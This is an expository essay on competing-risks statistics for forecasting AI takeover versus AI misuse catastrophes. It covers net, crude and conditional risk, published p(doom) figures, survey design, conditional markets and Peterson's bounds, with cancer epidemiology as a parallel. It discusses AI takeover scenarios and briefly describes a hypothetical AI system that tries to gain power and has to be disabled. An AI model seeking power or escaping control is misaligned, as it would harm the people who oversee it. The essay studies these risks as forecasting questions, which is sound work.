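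Cancer researchers often report net survival, a hypothetical measure of the chance that a patient would still be alive if the cancer were the only thing that could kill them. *Monitoring Temporal Trends in Cancer Survival* defends such measures against the call to stick to this world by pointing out that real-world measures do not isolate mortality from cancer. If fewer patients die of heart disease, more live long enough to die of cancer, even if cancer treatment is as good as before.

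Forecasts of takeover have the same problem. If the latent times are independent and the hazard of misuse doubles, the crude risk of takeover (the chance that it comes first) falls from 21% to 19%, while the net risk stays at 24%. AI systems are no better aligned, so someone who used the crude risk to judge whether alignment is improving would be misled.

### Net risk as the result of an intervention

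Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, define net risk without latent times. Let $Y = 1$ if the event of interest happens by the date, let $a$ stand for a treatment or policy, and let $\bar d = 0$ stand for an intervention that eliminates the competing event throughout. The crude and net risks are then

$$P(Y^{a} = 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(Y^{a,\,\bar d = 0} = 1),$$

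where the superscripts list what someone has done to the world. The difference between two net risks, one with the treatment and one without, is the treatment's direct effect, meaning the part that does not work through the competing event. For the forecaster, $a$ could be a programme of alignment research. Its direct effect would be the change it makes to the risk of takeover in a world where a stated intervention has eliminated misuse.

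Young and colleagues show why someone might want a direct effect by imagining that estrogen therapy for prostate cancer immediately kills every patient through heart disease. No patient then dies of prostate cancer, so the therapy appears to protect against it. They found a milder version of this pattern in a real trial of 125 men on high-dose estrogen and 127 on placebo. Prostate cancer killed 26 men in the estrogen group and 35 in the placebo group, while other causes killed 63 and 54, respectively. Over five years, estrogen lowered the estimated crude risk of death from prostate cancer by 6 or 7 percentage points. With other causes of death hypothetically eliminated, the estimated reduction was only 1 to 3 points. None of these effects could be statistically distinguished from zero.

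The new definition is still subject to Tsiatis's theorem. To estimate a net risk, one must assume that people who had the competing event would otherwise have faced the same risk as people with the same measured history who did not have it. Even a randomised trial can't guarantee this, because competing events such as heart attacks are not assigned at random. In the fragile-worlds model, the assumption would hold if the forecaster could tell which worlds are fragile. The independence formula would then give $1 - \sqrt{8/50} = 60\%$ for fragile worlds and zero for safe ones, and so the correct 30% overall.

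The definition also needs a clear account of how the competing event would be eliminated. Young and colleagues call their own direct-effect estimates ill-defined because nobody can eliminate all other causes of death. Elimination can be unrealistic even when the event is under human control. In a study of infections caught in hospital, discharge is a competing event. Doctors could delay it for some patients, but they would not keep everyone who had recovered. Likewise, a government could restrict access to new AI models but could not recall every copy already downloaded.

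Critics and defenders of net risk largely agree that it matters how a cause is removed. Prentice and colleagues called questions about removing a cause "not well posed until a mechanism for cause removal is specified", but added that sensible extrapolation is sometimes possible once one is. Their objection is decisive against a figure for "takeover risk absent misuse" that doesn't say how misuse would be removed, but much weaker against a figure for takeover risk under a particular policy that a government could adopt.

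### Splitting an intervention into parts

Later, *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (Stensrud, Young and colleagues, 2019) proposed imagining a treatment split into two components, one that acts on the event of interest and another that acts on the competing event, so that no event has to be eliminated. The estrogen in the prostate trial suppresses testosterone, which slows the cancer, and increases clotting factors, which raises the risk of fatal heart disease. Other treatments, including castration, suppress testosterone without raising cardiovascular risk. One can therefore ask what estrogen would do if it only suppressed testosterone, and a future trial could in principle check the answer.

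In the earlier example of weight control, suppose one component keeps models away from people who would misuse them, and the other stops AI systems from copying themselves elsewhere. The risk of takeover is 21% with neither component, 30% with only the first, and 20% with both. The policy's total effect on takeover risk is −1 percentage point, which combines +9 points through misuse and −10 points directly. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that the policy hardly affects takeover.

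This approach works only if the components can be separated. Stensrud and colleagues contrast estrogen with statins, which seem to reduce both dementia and death by lowering cholesterol. To separate those effects, they have to imagine a surgically implanted device that carries cholesterol past the small vessels of the brain. Checking users' identities is a fairly separate measure against misuse of a model. A filter that stops weights from leaving a data centre is more like a statin, because it blocks thieves and AI systems by the same mechanism.

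Estimating the separate effects from existing data also requires measuring the common causes of the two events, such as smoking in the prostate example or fragility in the forecast. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) extends the method to treatments that change these common causes, but the effects then no longer divide neatly into direct and indirect ones. *Multistate Models as a Framework for Estimand Specification in Clinical Trials* (2022) objects more generally that many proposals of this kind add hypothetical outcomes and so move further from the real world. That criticism is fair when no one could apply the components separately, but it has less force for AI policy, where a government could require identity checks without requiring anything else.

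### Stating the estimate

A forecaster can remove most of the ambiguity with one sentence stating when the intervention starts and whether it changes the risk of the catastrophe in question. The start time matters because preventing misuse only from the middle of the period would avert fewer misuse catastrophes. If the intervention changes the risk of the catastrophe in question, the figure is a risk under that policy, not a net risk. For a crude risk, the forecaster should instead state that the other catastrophe remains possible, and for a conditional risk, that nobody has observed it by the end of the period.

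> The [crude / conditional / net] risk of [catastrophe] between [start] and [end] is [x]%, assuming that [intervention] begins in [year], prevents [other catastrophe], and changes the risk of [catastrophe] by [amount, or zero].

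## Reading published AI risk figures and asking for better ones

AI researchers often express their worry as a single number, p(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, some mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. A forecaster who wants to know the risk of AI takeover if there were no misuse needs a number split by cause, and several people and panels have published one. Most of these numbers are crude risks, a few are too vague to classify, and none is clearly a net risk.

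### Christiano's breakdown

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published one of the most detailed breakdowns of AI risk in 2023. It is too old to use as a current forecast, but its wording is still instructive. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reports that he gave AI takeover a 22% chance: 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build, and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. He gave another 9% to most humans dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, and a further 15% to "messing it up in some other way", such as by creating a permanent dystopia.

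These figures add up to 46%, Christiano's probability that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete. Adding them is only valid if no future is counted twice, and Christiano labels the 9% "additional". The 22% is therefore a crude risk, which leaves out the takeovers that would have happened if a war or a dystopia had not come first.

The order of events is less clear. A takeover could follow a war that kills most people, and Christiano may have counted such futures under takeover, so the 22% may include a few takeovers that came second. The remaining 24% covers other ways Christiano had in mind, including humanity driving itself crazy or making unwise commitments. Those could happen without anyone using AI to cause a catastrophe, so the 24% is not a misuse risk.

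In the discussion that followed, Christiano estimated that if the world made no effort to avoid takeover, the chance of takeover by human-built systems would be 50% instead of 15%. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely, the chance of eventual takeover would be "maybe more like 80-90% conditioned on nothing else going wrong". This is the closest to a net risk among the figures discussed here, but "conditioned on" could mean either learning that nothing else went wrong or ensuring that nothing else did. Christiano also said the scenario isn't "a fully coherent counterfactual", but he was referring to what "no effort" means.

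The step from 22% to 80–90% changes the effort, the time horizon and the other risks together, so the figures don't show how much each contributes. On the conditional reading, the other risks contribute little, because discarding the 24% of futures that fail in other ways raises the 22% only to 29%.

### Catastrophes that can happen more than once

Since 2018, users of the forecasting site Metaculus have been estimating the chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure mode. The question is part of Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*. By mid-2026, 468 forecasters had put the chance at 25%, down from 46% in May 2023. The question's terms, quoted in *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, define a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years, and attribute it to AI if it results "principally from the deployment" of AI systems.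 That could include someone deploying AI to design a pathogen, so the question doesn't separate takeover from misuse.

The answer is conditional on a catastrophe happening. Despite the "if" in the question, it isn't a conditional risk, which requires that the competing catastrophe doesn't happen. Multiplying the answer by the probability of a catastrophe gives a crude risk. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* multiplies the figures of its time, 40% and 33%, to get 13%.

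Read literally, that is the chance that AI causes the first such catastrophe. But losing a tenth of the population doesn't end history. A nuclear war in 2040 and an AI catastrophe in 2070 could both happen, so the chance of an AI catastrophe at some point this century may be higher than 13%. Forecasters may not all have had the first catastrophe in mind. In one tally of the series, AI had 34%, nuclear war 30%, unlisted causes 21% and three smaller causes 20% between them, which makes 105% before adding bioengineering. (Different people answer each question, so some of the excess may be plain inconsistency.)

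The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the same 10% threshold. It had 169 participants and ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction from AI. The median superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts) gave 2.1% and 0.38%.

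The tournament's organisers counted AI as a proximate cause if the event would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" substantial AI involvement in the year before. They applied the same test to nuclear weapons, so a nuclear war that AI set off would count under both headings. The figures are crude risks for overlapping causes, so readers cannot subtract one figure from another.

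A but-for test only establishes whether a particular event depended on AI. It can be mistaken for a question about net risk because both involve removing a cause. If terrorists use AI to engineer a pandemic in 2040, the pandemic passes the test whether or not another catastrophe would otherwise have struck in 2041.

### Two essays that separate misalignment from other routes

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), an entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, comes closer to separating takeover from misuse. It gives a 5.7% chance of an irreversible catastrophe through loss of control and a 6.0% chance of one through other AI-related routes, such as an engineered pandemic. Both figures assume that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as humans in every area, by 2070.

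The essay starts from Metaculus forecasts and multiplies a 38% chance of a global catastrophe by AI's 46% share. It then divides by the probability of AGI by 2070, which it puts at more than 65%, to get a 26% chance of an AI-related catastrophe. The essay splits this 26% according to whether humans lose control and whether they recover. Each future belongs to exactly one part, so the 5.7% and 6.0% are crude risks given AGI. The largest part, 10.9%, covers catastrophes in which humans keep control and humanity recovers, and the essay doesn't estimate what happens later in those futures. If every future that recovers had the same 11.7% chance of a later irreversible catastrophe, the total would rise by 1.7 percentage points.

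A blogger's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone and a chance of about 8% that people use AI to bring this about in other ways. The wording suggests two crude risks, but the arithmetic behind the first suggests otherwise:

$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \approx 0.026.$$

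The factors are the chances that someone builds superintelligent agents, that the agents aren't aligned by default, that researchers fail to align them by other means, that near misses don't lead people to shut them down, and that they could defeat humanity. No factor allows for a misuse catastrophe striking first, so the product looks more like a net risk than a crude one. If misuse and takeover are independent, it hardly matters which it is, since the crude risk would be at least 2.4% even if misuse always struck early. It could matter more if worlds prone to a misuse catastrophe are also prone to a takeover.

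### Surveys from 2026

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public carried out in May and June. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gives a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 15% chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause. Assuming slow progress, the AI figure is 2%.

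The risk without AI could be higher than the 5% left after subtraction, because some of the worlds that suffer an AI catastrophe might otherwise have suffered a different one. The panel also disagreed about whether AI can be separated from the other causes. Experts who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, while others regarded the main non-AI routes as substantial risks in their own right. If the first group is right, removing AI would also change the risk of other catastrophes, such as nuclear war.

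*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) presents the judgements of 272 experts on 24 separate AI risks. They thought 18 of these had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* defines a catastrophic outcome as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation. One large cyberattack could meet this definition under several of the 24 headings, and it would not prevent any other catastrophe. The figures are therefore crude risks of events that can overlap and recur. The experts also judged a scenario with practical mitigations. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the risks from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks both stayed above 10% in that scenario. This is closer to an intervention, but it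 does not show how controlling weapons and cyberattacks alone would change the risk from dangerous capabilities.

Some survey results can be mistaken for risk estimates. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) polled national security specialists between April and July 2026. In IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), 72% of them rank misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to the United States. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 33% expect AI to be operating irretrievably beyond human control within ten years. The 33% is the share of respondents who expect this, which could differ greatly from the probability a typical respondent would give.

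In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees before the event. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The organisers did not ask them to divide their estimates by cause. When asked about priorities, 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from seizing power with AI.

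A definition can also combine misalignment and misuse. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, gives a 59% chance that misalignment causes systemic damage by 2046, but its definition of misalignment includes "deliberate misuse at scale".

| Figure | What decides the reading | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 22% | The other parts are "additional" | Crude |
| Christiano, 80–90% | "conditioned on nothing else going wrong" | Conditional or net |
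| Metaculus, 25% | "If a global catastrophe occurs" | AI's share of catastrophes, crude once multiplied by the chance of one |
| Persuasion tournament, 12% | "but for" AI involvement | Crude, with overlapping causes |
| Contest essay, 5.7% | Every future belongs to one category | Crude, given AGI |
| Book review, 2.6% | No allowance for misuse striking first | Unclear |
| 2026 expert panel, 10% | "AI-related", given rapid progress | Crude, with overlapping causes |
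| FutureSearch, 59% | Misalignment includes misuse | Unclear |

### Asking whether the other catastrophe would have followed

None of these forecasters published the number needed to turn a crude risk into a net one, which is how often the second catastrophe would have followed if someone had prevented the first. An interviewer can get it by asking two questions:

> 1. Of 100 worlds like ours, in how many does takeover come first by [date], in how many does a misuse catastrophe come first, and in how many does neither happen?
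> 2. Take the worlds where misuse comes first. Suppose [intervention] had prevented that catastrophe and any later misuse catastrophe, and had changed nothing else. In how many of them would a takeover have happened by [date]?

The interviewer then repeats the second question with the catastrophes swapped. It helps to divide the worlds by when the first catastrophe strikes, because an early one leaves more time for the other to follow. Dividing them by type of catastrophe helps too. Here is how a forecaster might answer:

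| First catastrophe | Half of the period | Worlds out of 100 | Worlds where the other would have followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: pandemic | First | 5 | 3 |
| Misuse: pandemic | Second | 5 | 1 |
| Misuse: coup | First | 5 | 4 |
| Misuse: coup | Second | 6 | 1 |
| Takeover | First | 8 | 3 |
| Takeover | Second | 13 | 1 |
| Neither | – | 58 | – |

Takeover comes first in 21 worlds and would have followed misuse in another $3 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 9$, so its net risk is 30%. Misuse comes first in 21 worlds and would have followed takeover in another 4, so its net risk is 25%. This forecaster might think that early coups succeed where armies have given AI systems a lot of control, and that those systems would often have seized power themselves. Someone who disagrees can dispute the 4 in that row instead of the 30%.

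The second question has to rule out later misuse catastrophes as well. Otherwise a forecaster may imagine that a second pandemic follows the foiled one and prevents the takeover. The forecaster should also imagine that the plot fails unnoticed, because a publicised near miss might lead governments to restrict AI, which would change the risk of takeover.

Real interventions do change other things, and two more questions can cover that. In how many of the takeover-first worlds would the intervention prevent the takeover? And in how many of the worlds with neither catastrophe would it cause one? If the answers are $a$ and $c$, and $b$ is the number of misuse-first worlds in which takeover would happen under the intervention, the number of worlds with a takeover is

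$$21 - a + b + c.$$

The ban on open release in the previous section had $a = 0$, $b = 9$ and $c = 7$, which gives 37. Tight control of model weights, which prevented a third of all takeovers, had $a = 7$, $b = 6$ and $c = 0$, which gives 20.

Answers to questions like these depend on how the questions are presented. In research connected with the persuasion tournament, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one way of asking and one in 15 million with another. The estimates may have differed because the versions showed different example probabilities or because one used odds instead of percentages. An interviewer should therefore leave out sample answers, including the table above, and use the same format for everyone. For much smaller risks, asking about 10,000 worlds works better than asking about 100.

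The interviewer can also ask for the probability of takeover given that no misuse catastrophe happens, which should be 27%. A forecaster who says 30% is probably estimating the probability of takeover if misuse were prevented, so the interviewer should explain the difference and ask again.

Christiano said that the 2023 figures had "0.5 significant figures" and that an answer might be 33% one day and 66% another. That uncertainty is a reason to ask for a range in the last column. If the 9 could be anything from 4 to 15, the net risk of takeover is between 25% and 36%.

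With a panel, one should calculate each member's net risk before taking the median. Suppose three forecasters give crude takeover risks of 10%, 20% and 30%, and think that takeover would have followed misuse in a further 10%, 0% and 5% of worlds. Their net risks are 20%, 20% and 35%, so the median is 20%. Adding the median crude risk (20%) to the median further risk (5%) would give 25%, which none of them believes. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute likewise calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk before taking the median, which was 67%.

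### Conditional trees

Forecasters already have a method for breaking a distant risk into manageable questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about extinction from AI by 2100, and asked which earlier events would change their minds. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

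From those answers, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each question's value of information, which is high if the event is reasonably likely and would change a forecaster's mind a lot. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, their questions were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Their best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, had 6.3% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

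The method is useful for deciding what to watch, but it produces conditional probabilities. In one of the events, developers have to disable an expensive AI system after it tries to gain power. News of this would worry many people more, because it is evidence that AI systems are hard to align, but it might also lower the actual risk by prompting stricter rules. The forecaster's answer combines the two effects. To isolate the second, an interviewer would have to ask what would happen if someone staged such an incident.

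### Scoring the answers

Scoring rules give forecasters a reason to say what they believe. The Brier score penalises a forecast $r$ by $(r - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is $p$ expects the smallest penalty from reporting $p$.

One can in principle score a forecast of which catastrophe comes first, because by the forecast's end date a takeover, a misuse catastrophe or neither will have happened, but a catastrophe may leave nobody alive to score it. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* notes that traders who bet on extinction can never collect, which gives them a reason to bet on survival. To get around this, Yudkowsky posted a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but set it to close in 2027 so that traders could profit from changes in the price. Its price was 13%,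 compared with 5% for a similar question without the early close. Differences in who traded on each question might also explain the gap.

Short-term questions can test forecasters only indirectly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions have known outcomes. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well on them, so the results give little reason to prefer either the experts' 12% or the superforecasters' 2.1% for an AI catastrophe by 2100.

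Another option is to score forecasters against each other. On its long-run questions, the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. The institute's expert panel has similarly asked members what percentage of the panel will choose each scenario in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) correctly objects that the answers aren't probabilities of the scenarios. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) discusses prediction markets that settle without any outcome, and concludes that traders can only be relied on to tell the truth if they share a common prior, meaning that they would agree if they had the same evidence. People who disagree about how takeover and misuse depend on each other may well not share a common prior.

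A forecast of conditional risk can be scored only if its condition holds, which has a 79% chance of happening in the running example. A forecaster can therefore expect the best score by reporting 27%, even if they put the net risk at 30%. Over many questions, forecasters scored this way would learn to give conditional answers to questions about prevention.

Nobody can score the last column of the elicitation table, because it counts catastrophes that never get the chance to happen. If a government carries out the intervention and it works, people will see whether takeover happens under that policy, which would test the forecast against a single outcome.

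### The dispute over conditional markets

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed making decisions with conditional markets, a system called futarchy. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, uses Tesla as an example. People bet in two markets on the company's share price in six months. One market cancels all bets unless the board fires Elon Musk, and the other cancels them unless Musk stays. If the price is higher in the first market, perhaps the board should fire Musk. Dynomight objects that such markets show probabilistic relationships, not causal ones. Dynomight's earlier post *Prediction market does not imply causation* makes the same point: "Conditional prediction markets give you conditional probabilities."

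The fragile-worlds model shows how badly this could mislead a government. Suppose a strict AI security regime would prevent all misuse and half of takeovers. Adopting it everywhere would lower takeover risk from 21% to 15%. But suppose governments respond to warning signs, so they adopt the regime in 40 of the 50 fragile worlds and only 10 of the 50 safe ones. Takeover then happens in 24% of the worlds with the regime and 8% of those without it. Traders who can't tell which kind of world they are in would price the two markets at those percentages, and a helpful policy would appear to triple the risk.

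Hanson accepts that the problem exists. *Decision Selection Bias* says that decision-makers want to know what each option would cause, but markets estimate outcomes conditional on each option being chosen. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* argues that good design can deal with this problem. One remedy is to let people who have the decision-makers' information trade, and to announce the timing of the decision just before it is made. If traders can see the same warning signs as the government, they learn nothing new from the decision. In a fragile world they would price takeover at 30% with the regime and 42% without it, which correctly favours the regime.

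The other remedy is to make some decisions at random and have the market pay out only on those. If a coin toss determined whether governments adopted the regime, fragile worlds would be no more likely to have it than safe ones, and the prices would be 15% and 21%.

Random decisions also reduce traders' incentive to misreport. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that traders may gain by misreporting if the government always picks the option with the best price. Suppose the market correctly gives identity checks an 80% chance of avoiding takeover but gives a ban on open release only 30%, and one trader knows the right figure for the ban is 75%. If the trader corrects the price to 75%, the government chooses identity checks and the bets on the ban are void. If the trader pushes the price to 81% instead, the government adopts the ban, which is the worse policy, and the trader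 profits from having moved the price much closer to the truth.

The solution is to choose the policy by a lottery that gives every option some chance, and to scale payments inversely to that chance. If the lottery selects the ban only 1% of the time, traders' gains and losses on it must be 100 times as large when it is selected. Traders then expect the same profit on each option as in an ordinary market, and have no reason to misreport. But someone has to finance those payments, and the government has to be willing to adopt a policy it thinks is worse. This is more plausible for a pilot scheme with results in a year than for a policy meant to prevent the end of civilisation.

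Dynomight's objection is right about a market conditional on no misuse catastrophe. Hanson's remedies apply to decisions, and nobody randomizes whether a terrorist attack succeeds. In the running example, such a market would settle near 27% even if it were well designed. The remedies could work for a market on a particular policy if its traders are well informed or the policy is chosen by lottery.

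The same caution applies to surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute describes its slow and rapid scenarios as a way to "partially identify" the extra risk from fast AI progress. The experts' median risk estimates for 2100 are 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. This fivefold difference measures the effect of speed only if the scenarios are otherwise alike. Rapid progress might be more likely where regulation is weak, and weak regulation could add risk however fast AI progresses.

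Forecasts can also influence the decisions they depend on. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes accuracy under the condition that occurs from accuracy under the conditions that don't. If a forecast of high takeover risk without the security regime persuades a government to adopt the regime, only the forecast of risk with the regime can be checked, and the one that persuaded the government may have been wrong without anyone finding out.

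## Bounding the answer without assuming independence

A forecaster who has no idea how often a takeover would have followed a misuse catastrophe can still put limits on the net risk of takeover, using only the crude risks. Peterson published these limits in 1976, and they take two lines to derive. The gap between net and crude risk, $P(T_2 < T_1 \le \tau)$, counts only worlds where misuse comes first, so it is at most $F_2(\tau)$:

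$$0 \le G_1(\tau) - F_1(\tau) \le F_2(\tau),$$

$$\text{so} \quad F_1(\tau) \le G_1(\tau) \le F_1(\tau) + F_2(\tau).$$

The net risk of a cause is therefore at least its crude risk and at most the probability that any of the causes occurs. In the running example, these bounds are 21% and 42%, the same range that the four models span. Takeover follows in none of the 21 misuse-first worlds at the lower bound and in all of them at the upper bound.

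(The upper limit is slightly lower if misuse has some chance of striking on the last day itself, because a takeover then has no time to follow. If 5 of the 21 misuse catastrophes were coups on an election day that was also the final day of the forecast, the limit would be 37%. Bedford and Meilijson added this correction to Peterson's result.)

### Christiano's figures

We can apply the same bounds to Christiano's 2023 estimates if we treat them as a partition of the future, with takeover in 22% of cases, some other irreversible failure in 24% and neither in 54%. Without the other failures, the risk of takeover would be between 22% and 46%. If the causes are independent and their hazards keep the ratio 22 to 24 throughout, it would be

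$$1 - 0.54^{22/46} \approx 25.5\%.$$

Using the conditional risk of $22/76$, or about 29%, means assuming that takeover would have followed in 29% of the futures that failed in other ways. The independence calculation implies only about 15%.

Treating the figures as a partition assumes that they cover the same period. Christiano limited the 46% total to ten years but set no such limit on the 22%. He later said that almost all of the 22% falls within those ten years, so the assumption introduces little error.

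It also assumes that the other failures are final, which is more doubtful. Suppose 2 of the 22 points were takeovers that happened only because a war had led armies to hand control to AI systems. Preventing the war would prevent those takeovers too, so the risk could be as low as 20%.

The upper limit of 46% applies only to a policy that prevents all the other failures. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* attributes 9 of the 24 percentage points for other failures to non-takeover deaths. If a policy prevented only those deaths, takeover would be the first failure in 22% to 31% of futures.

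### When the range is narrow enough to use

The width of the range equals the crude risk of the competing cause. The table keeps the crude risk of takeover at 21% and varies the crude risk of misuse. The independence figures assume a constant ratio between the two hazards.

| Crude risk of misuse | Net risk of takeover | Net risk of takeover under independence | Net risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
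| 1% | 21–22% | 21% | 1–22% |
| 21% | 21–42% | 24% | 21–42% |
| 50% | 21–71% | 31% | 50–71% |

If the crude risk of misuse is 1%, the forecaster can almost ignore dependence when estimating the net risk of takeover. If it is 50%, the bounds add almost nothing to what the forecaster already knew. But a range that is narrow for one cause can be very wide for the other. In the top row, the net risk of misuse could be up to 22 times its crude risk, because takeover may be preventing many misuse catastrophes that would have happened later.

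A wide range is still enough to answer some questions. For example, the bounds in the middle row show that preventing misuse would leave a takeover risk of more than 20%, but not whether it would be more than 30%. The bounds can never show which catastrophe would be more likely on its own, because both ranges have the same upper end. Even in the bottom row, takeover might have a net risk of 71% and misuse only 50%.

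The range also widens over longer forecasts, since misuse has more time to occur first. Bounds for the next two years may be narrow even if those for the next fifty are nearly useless.

### Curves that fit between the bounds but are impossible

Peterson's bounds apply to each date separately. Crowder found a further restriction on how net risk can change over time. At any date $t$, the gap between net and crude risk is the probability that misuse came first and takeover would have followed by $t$. This gap can't shrink as $t$ increases, because a takeover that would have happened by 2035 would also have happened by 2040. So net risk must rise by at least as much as crude risk over any interval.

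Suppose that, out of 100 worlds, takeover comes first in 8 during the first half of the period and 13 during the second, while misuse comes first in 10 and 11. The net risk of takeover must then be between 8% and 18% at the midpoint and between 21% and 42% at the end. A forecaster who gives 17% at the midpoint and 25% at the end satisfies both bounds, but the two answers are inconsistent because the 13 worlds where takeover comes first in the second half would raise the net risk from 17% to at least 30%.

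Bedford and Meilijson proved that any curve that stays between Peterson's bounds and obeys Crowder's rule is a possible net risk curve, apart from some that touch the upper bound too often. Every value from 21% to 42% therefore remains possible at a single date. Crowder's rule helps when someone gives estimates for several dates or assumes something about the shape of the curve.

*The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* (Bedford and Meilijson, 1995) gives an example from quality control. Some machines have a constant failure rate and last one year on average. An inspector detects every machine that would fail within its first year and removes it before use. An analyst knows that the failure rate is constant, but not what it is or how the inspector chooses. Given enough records, Peterson's bounds place the average lifetime between one year and about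 7.4 years. Adding Crowder's rule leaves one year as the only possible value.

An assumption about shape can also show which way the independence calculation errs. Suppose the cause-specific hazards of takeover and misuse are constant, and takeover acting alone would also strike at a constant rate $\lambda$. Then, as Lindqvist shows,

$$\lambda_1 \le \lambda < \lambda_1 + \lambda_2.$$

The lower limit holds because misuse has not yet removed any worlds at the start of the period, so if takeover were the only risk, it would have to occur at least as fast as the recorded rate. In the running example, this raises the lower limit from 21% to 24%, exactly the figure under independence. Assuming independence then gives the most optimistic estimate possible, which is why Bedford and Meilijson warn engineers against relying on it.

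A forecaster shouldn't treat 24% as a safe minimum, though. A constant rate of takeover is hard to believe while AI systems are becoming more capable. In Tsiatis's example, where the cause-specific hazards rise over time, the independence calculation is too pessimistic.

### Cancer and heart disease in the United States

Bounds have also helped with a long-running dispute about cancer. President Nixon declared war on cancer in 1971, and thirty years later many people thought the war had failed. The age-adjusted death rate from cancer was about 199 per 100,000 Americans in both 1973 and 2000, while deaths from cardiovascular disease had fallen steeply. In *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006) asked whether the fall in cardiovascular deaths was concealing progress against cancer.

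Smoking, obesity and heavy drinking make both heart disease and cancer more likely, so many of the people who escaped a fatal heart attack were probably also prone to cancer. Cancer deaths could then hold steady even if each person's chances of avoiding or surviving cancer had improved.

Honoré and Lleras-Muney used census counts and death certificates for 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000 to analyse black and white men and women separately, between the ages of 45 and 80. They tried Peterson's bounds first. An earlier draft (Honoré and Lleras-Muney, 2004) illustrates these with a population in which 15% have died of cardiovascular disease and 10% of cancer by age 60. If cancer were the only cause of death, between 75% and 90% would be alive at 60. With the real data, the bounds for 1970 and 2000 were so wide that cancer survival might have risen or fallen between those years.

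Someone tracking takeover risk could have the same problem. If the crude risk fell from 21% to 10% for misuse and stayed at 21% for takeover, the range for the net risk of takeover would change from 21–42% to 21–31%. The net risk could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

To narrow the bounds, Honoré and Lleras-Muney assumed that other causes of death were independent of cancer and cardiovascular disease, but let those two depend on each other in any way. They also assumed that progress since 1970 had multiplied everyone's latent time to death from cancer by the same number, $\alpha$, and everyone's latent time to death from cardiovascular disease by another, $\beta$. They assumed that the rest of the joint distribution, including the dependence between the two diseases, had stayed the same.

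For each pair of values $(\alpha, \beta)$, a computer then looked for a joint distribution of latent times that would reproduce the death records of both years. Honoré and Lleras-Muney kept the pairs that came closest. The 2004 draft reports these increases in time until death from cancer between 1970 and 2000:

| Group | Assuming independence | Allowing any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 6% | 13–15% |
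| White women | 9% | 20–21% |
| Black men | 0–3% | 7% |
| Black women | 0–3% | 16% |

Dropping the independence assumption more than doubled the estimated improvement in every group. The published paper likewise reports much larger improvements than earlier research had found. The results for black Americans are less reliable, partly because their ages were often wrong in the census and on death certificates.

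The contrast was sharper for lung cancer, which shares a major cause, smoking, with heart disease. Under independence, white men's time until death from lung cancer appeared to have fallen by 3%. Allowing dependence changed the estimate to an 18% increase.

The estimates for cardiovascular disease hardly changed without the independence assumption. For white men, time until death from it rose by about 39% either way. Honoré and Lleras-Muney explain that cardiovascular disease was the largest cause of death, so other causes first killed relatively few of the people who would have died of it. Ignoring dependence is more dangerous when estimating a small risk that competes with a large one.

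These bounds are narrow mainly because of the assumption about multipliers. The 2006 *Supplement to "Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer"* drops that assumption for cardiovascular disease but keeps it for cancer. The bounds on the change in white men's time until death from cancer then range from a 35% fall to more than a doubling.

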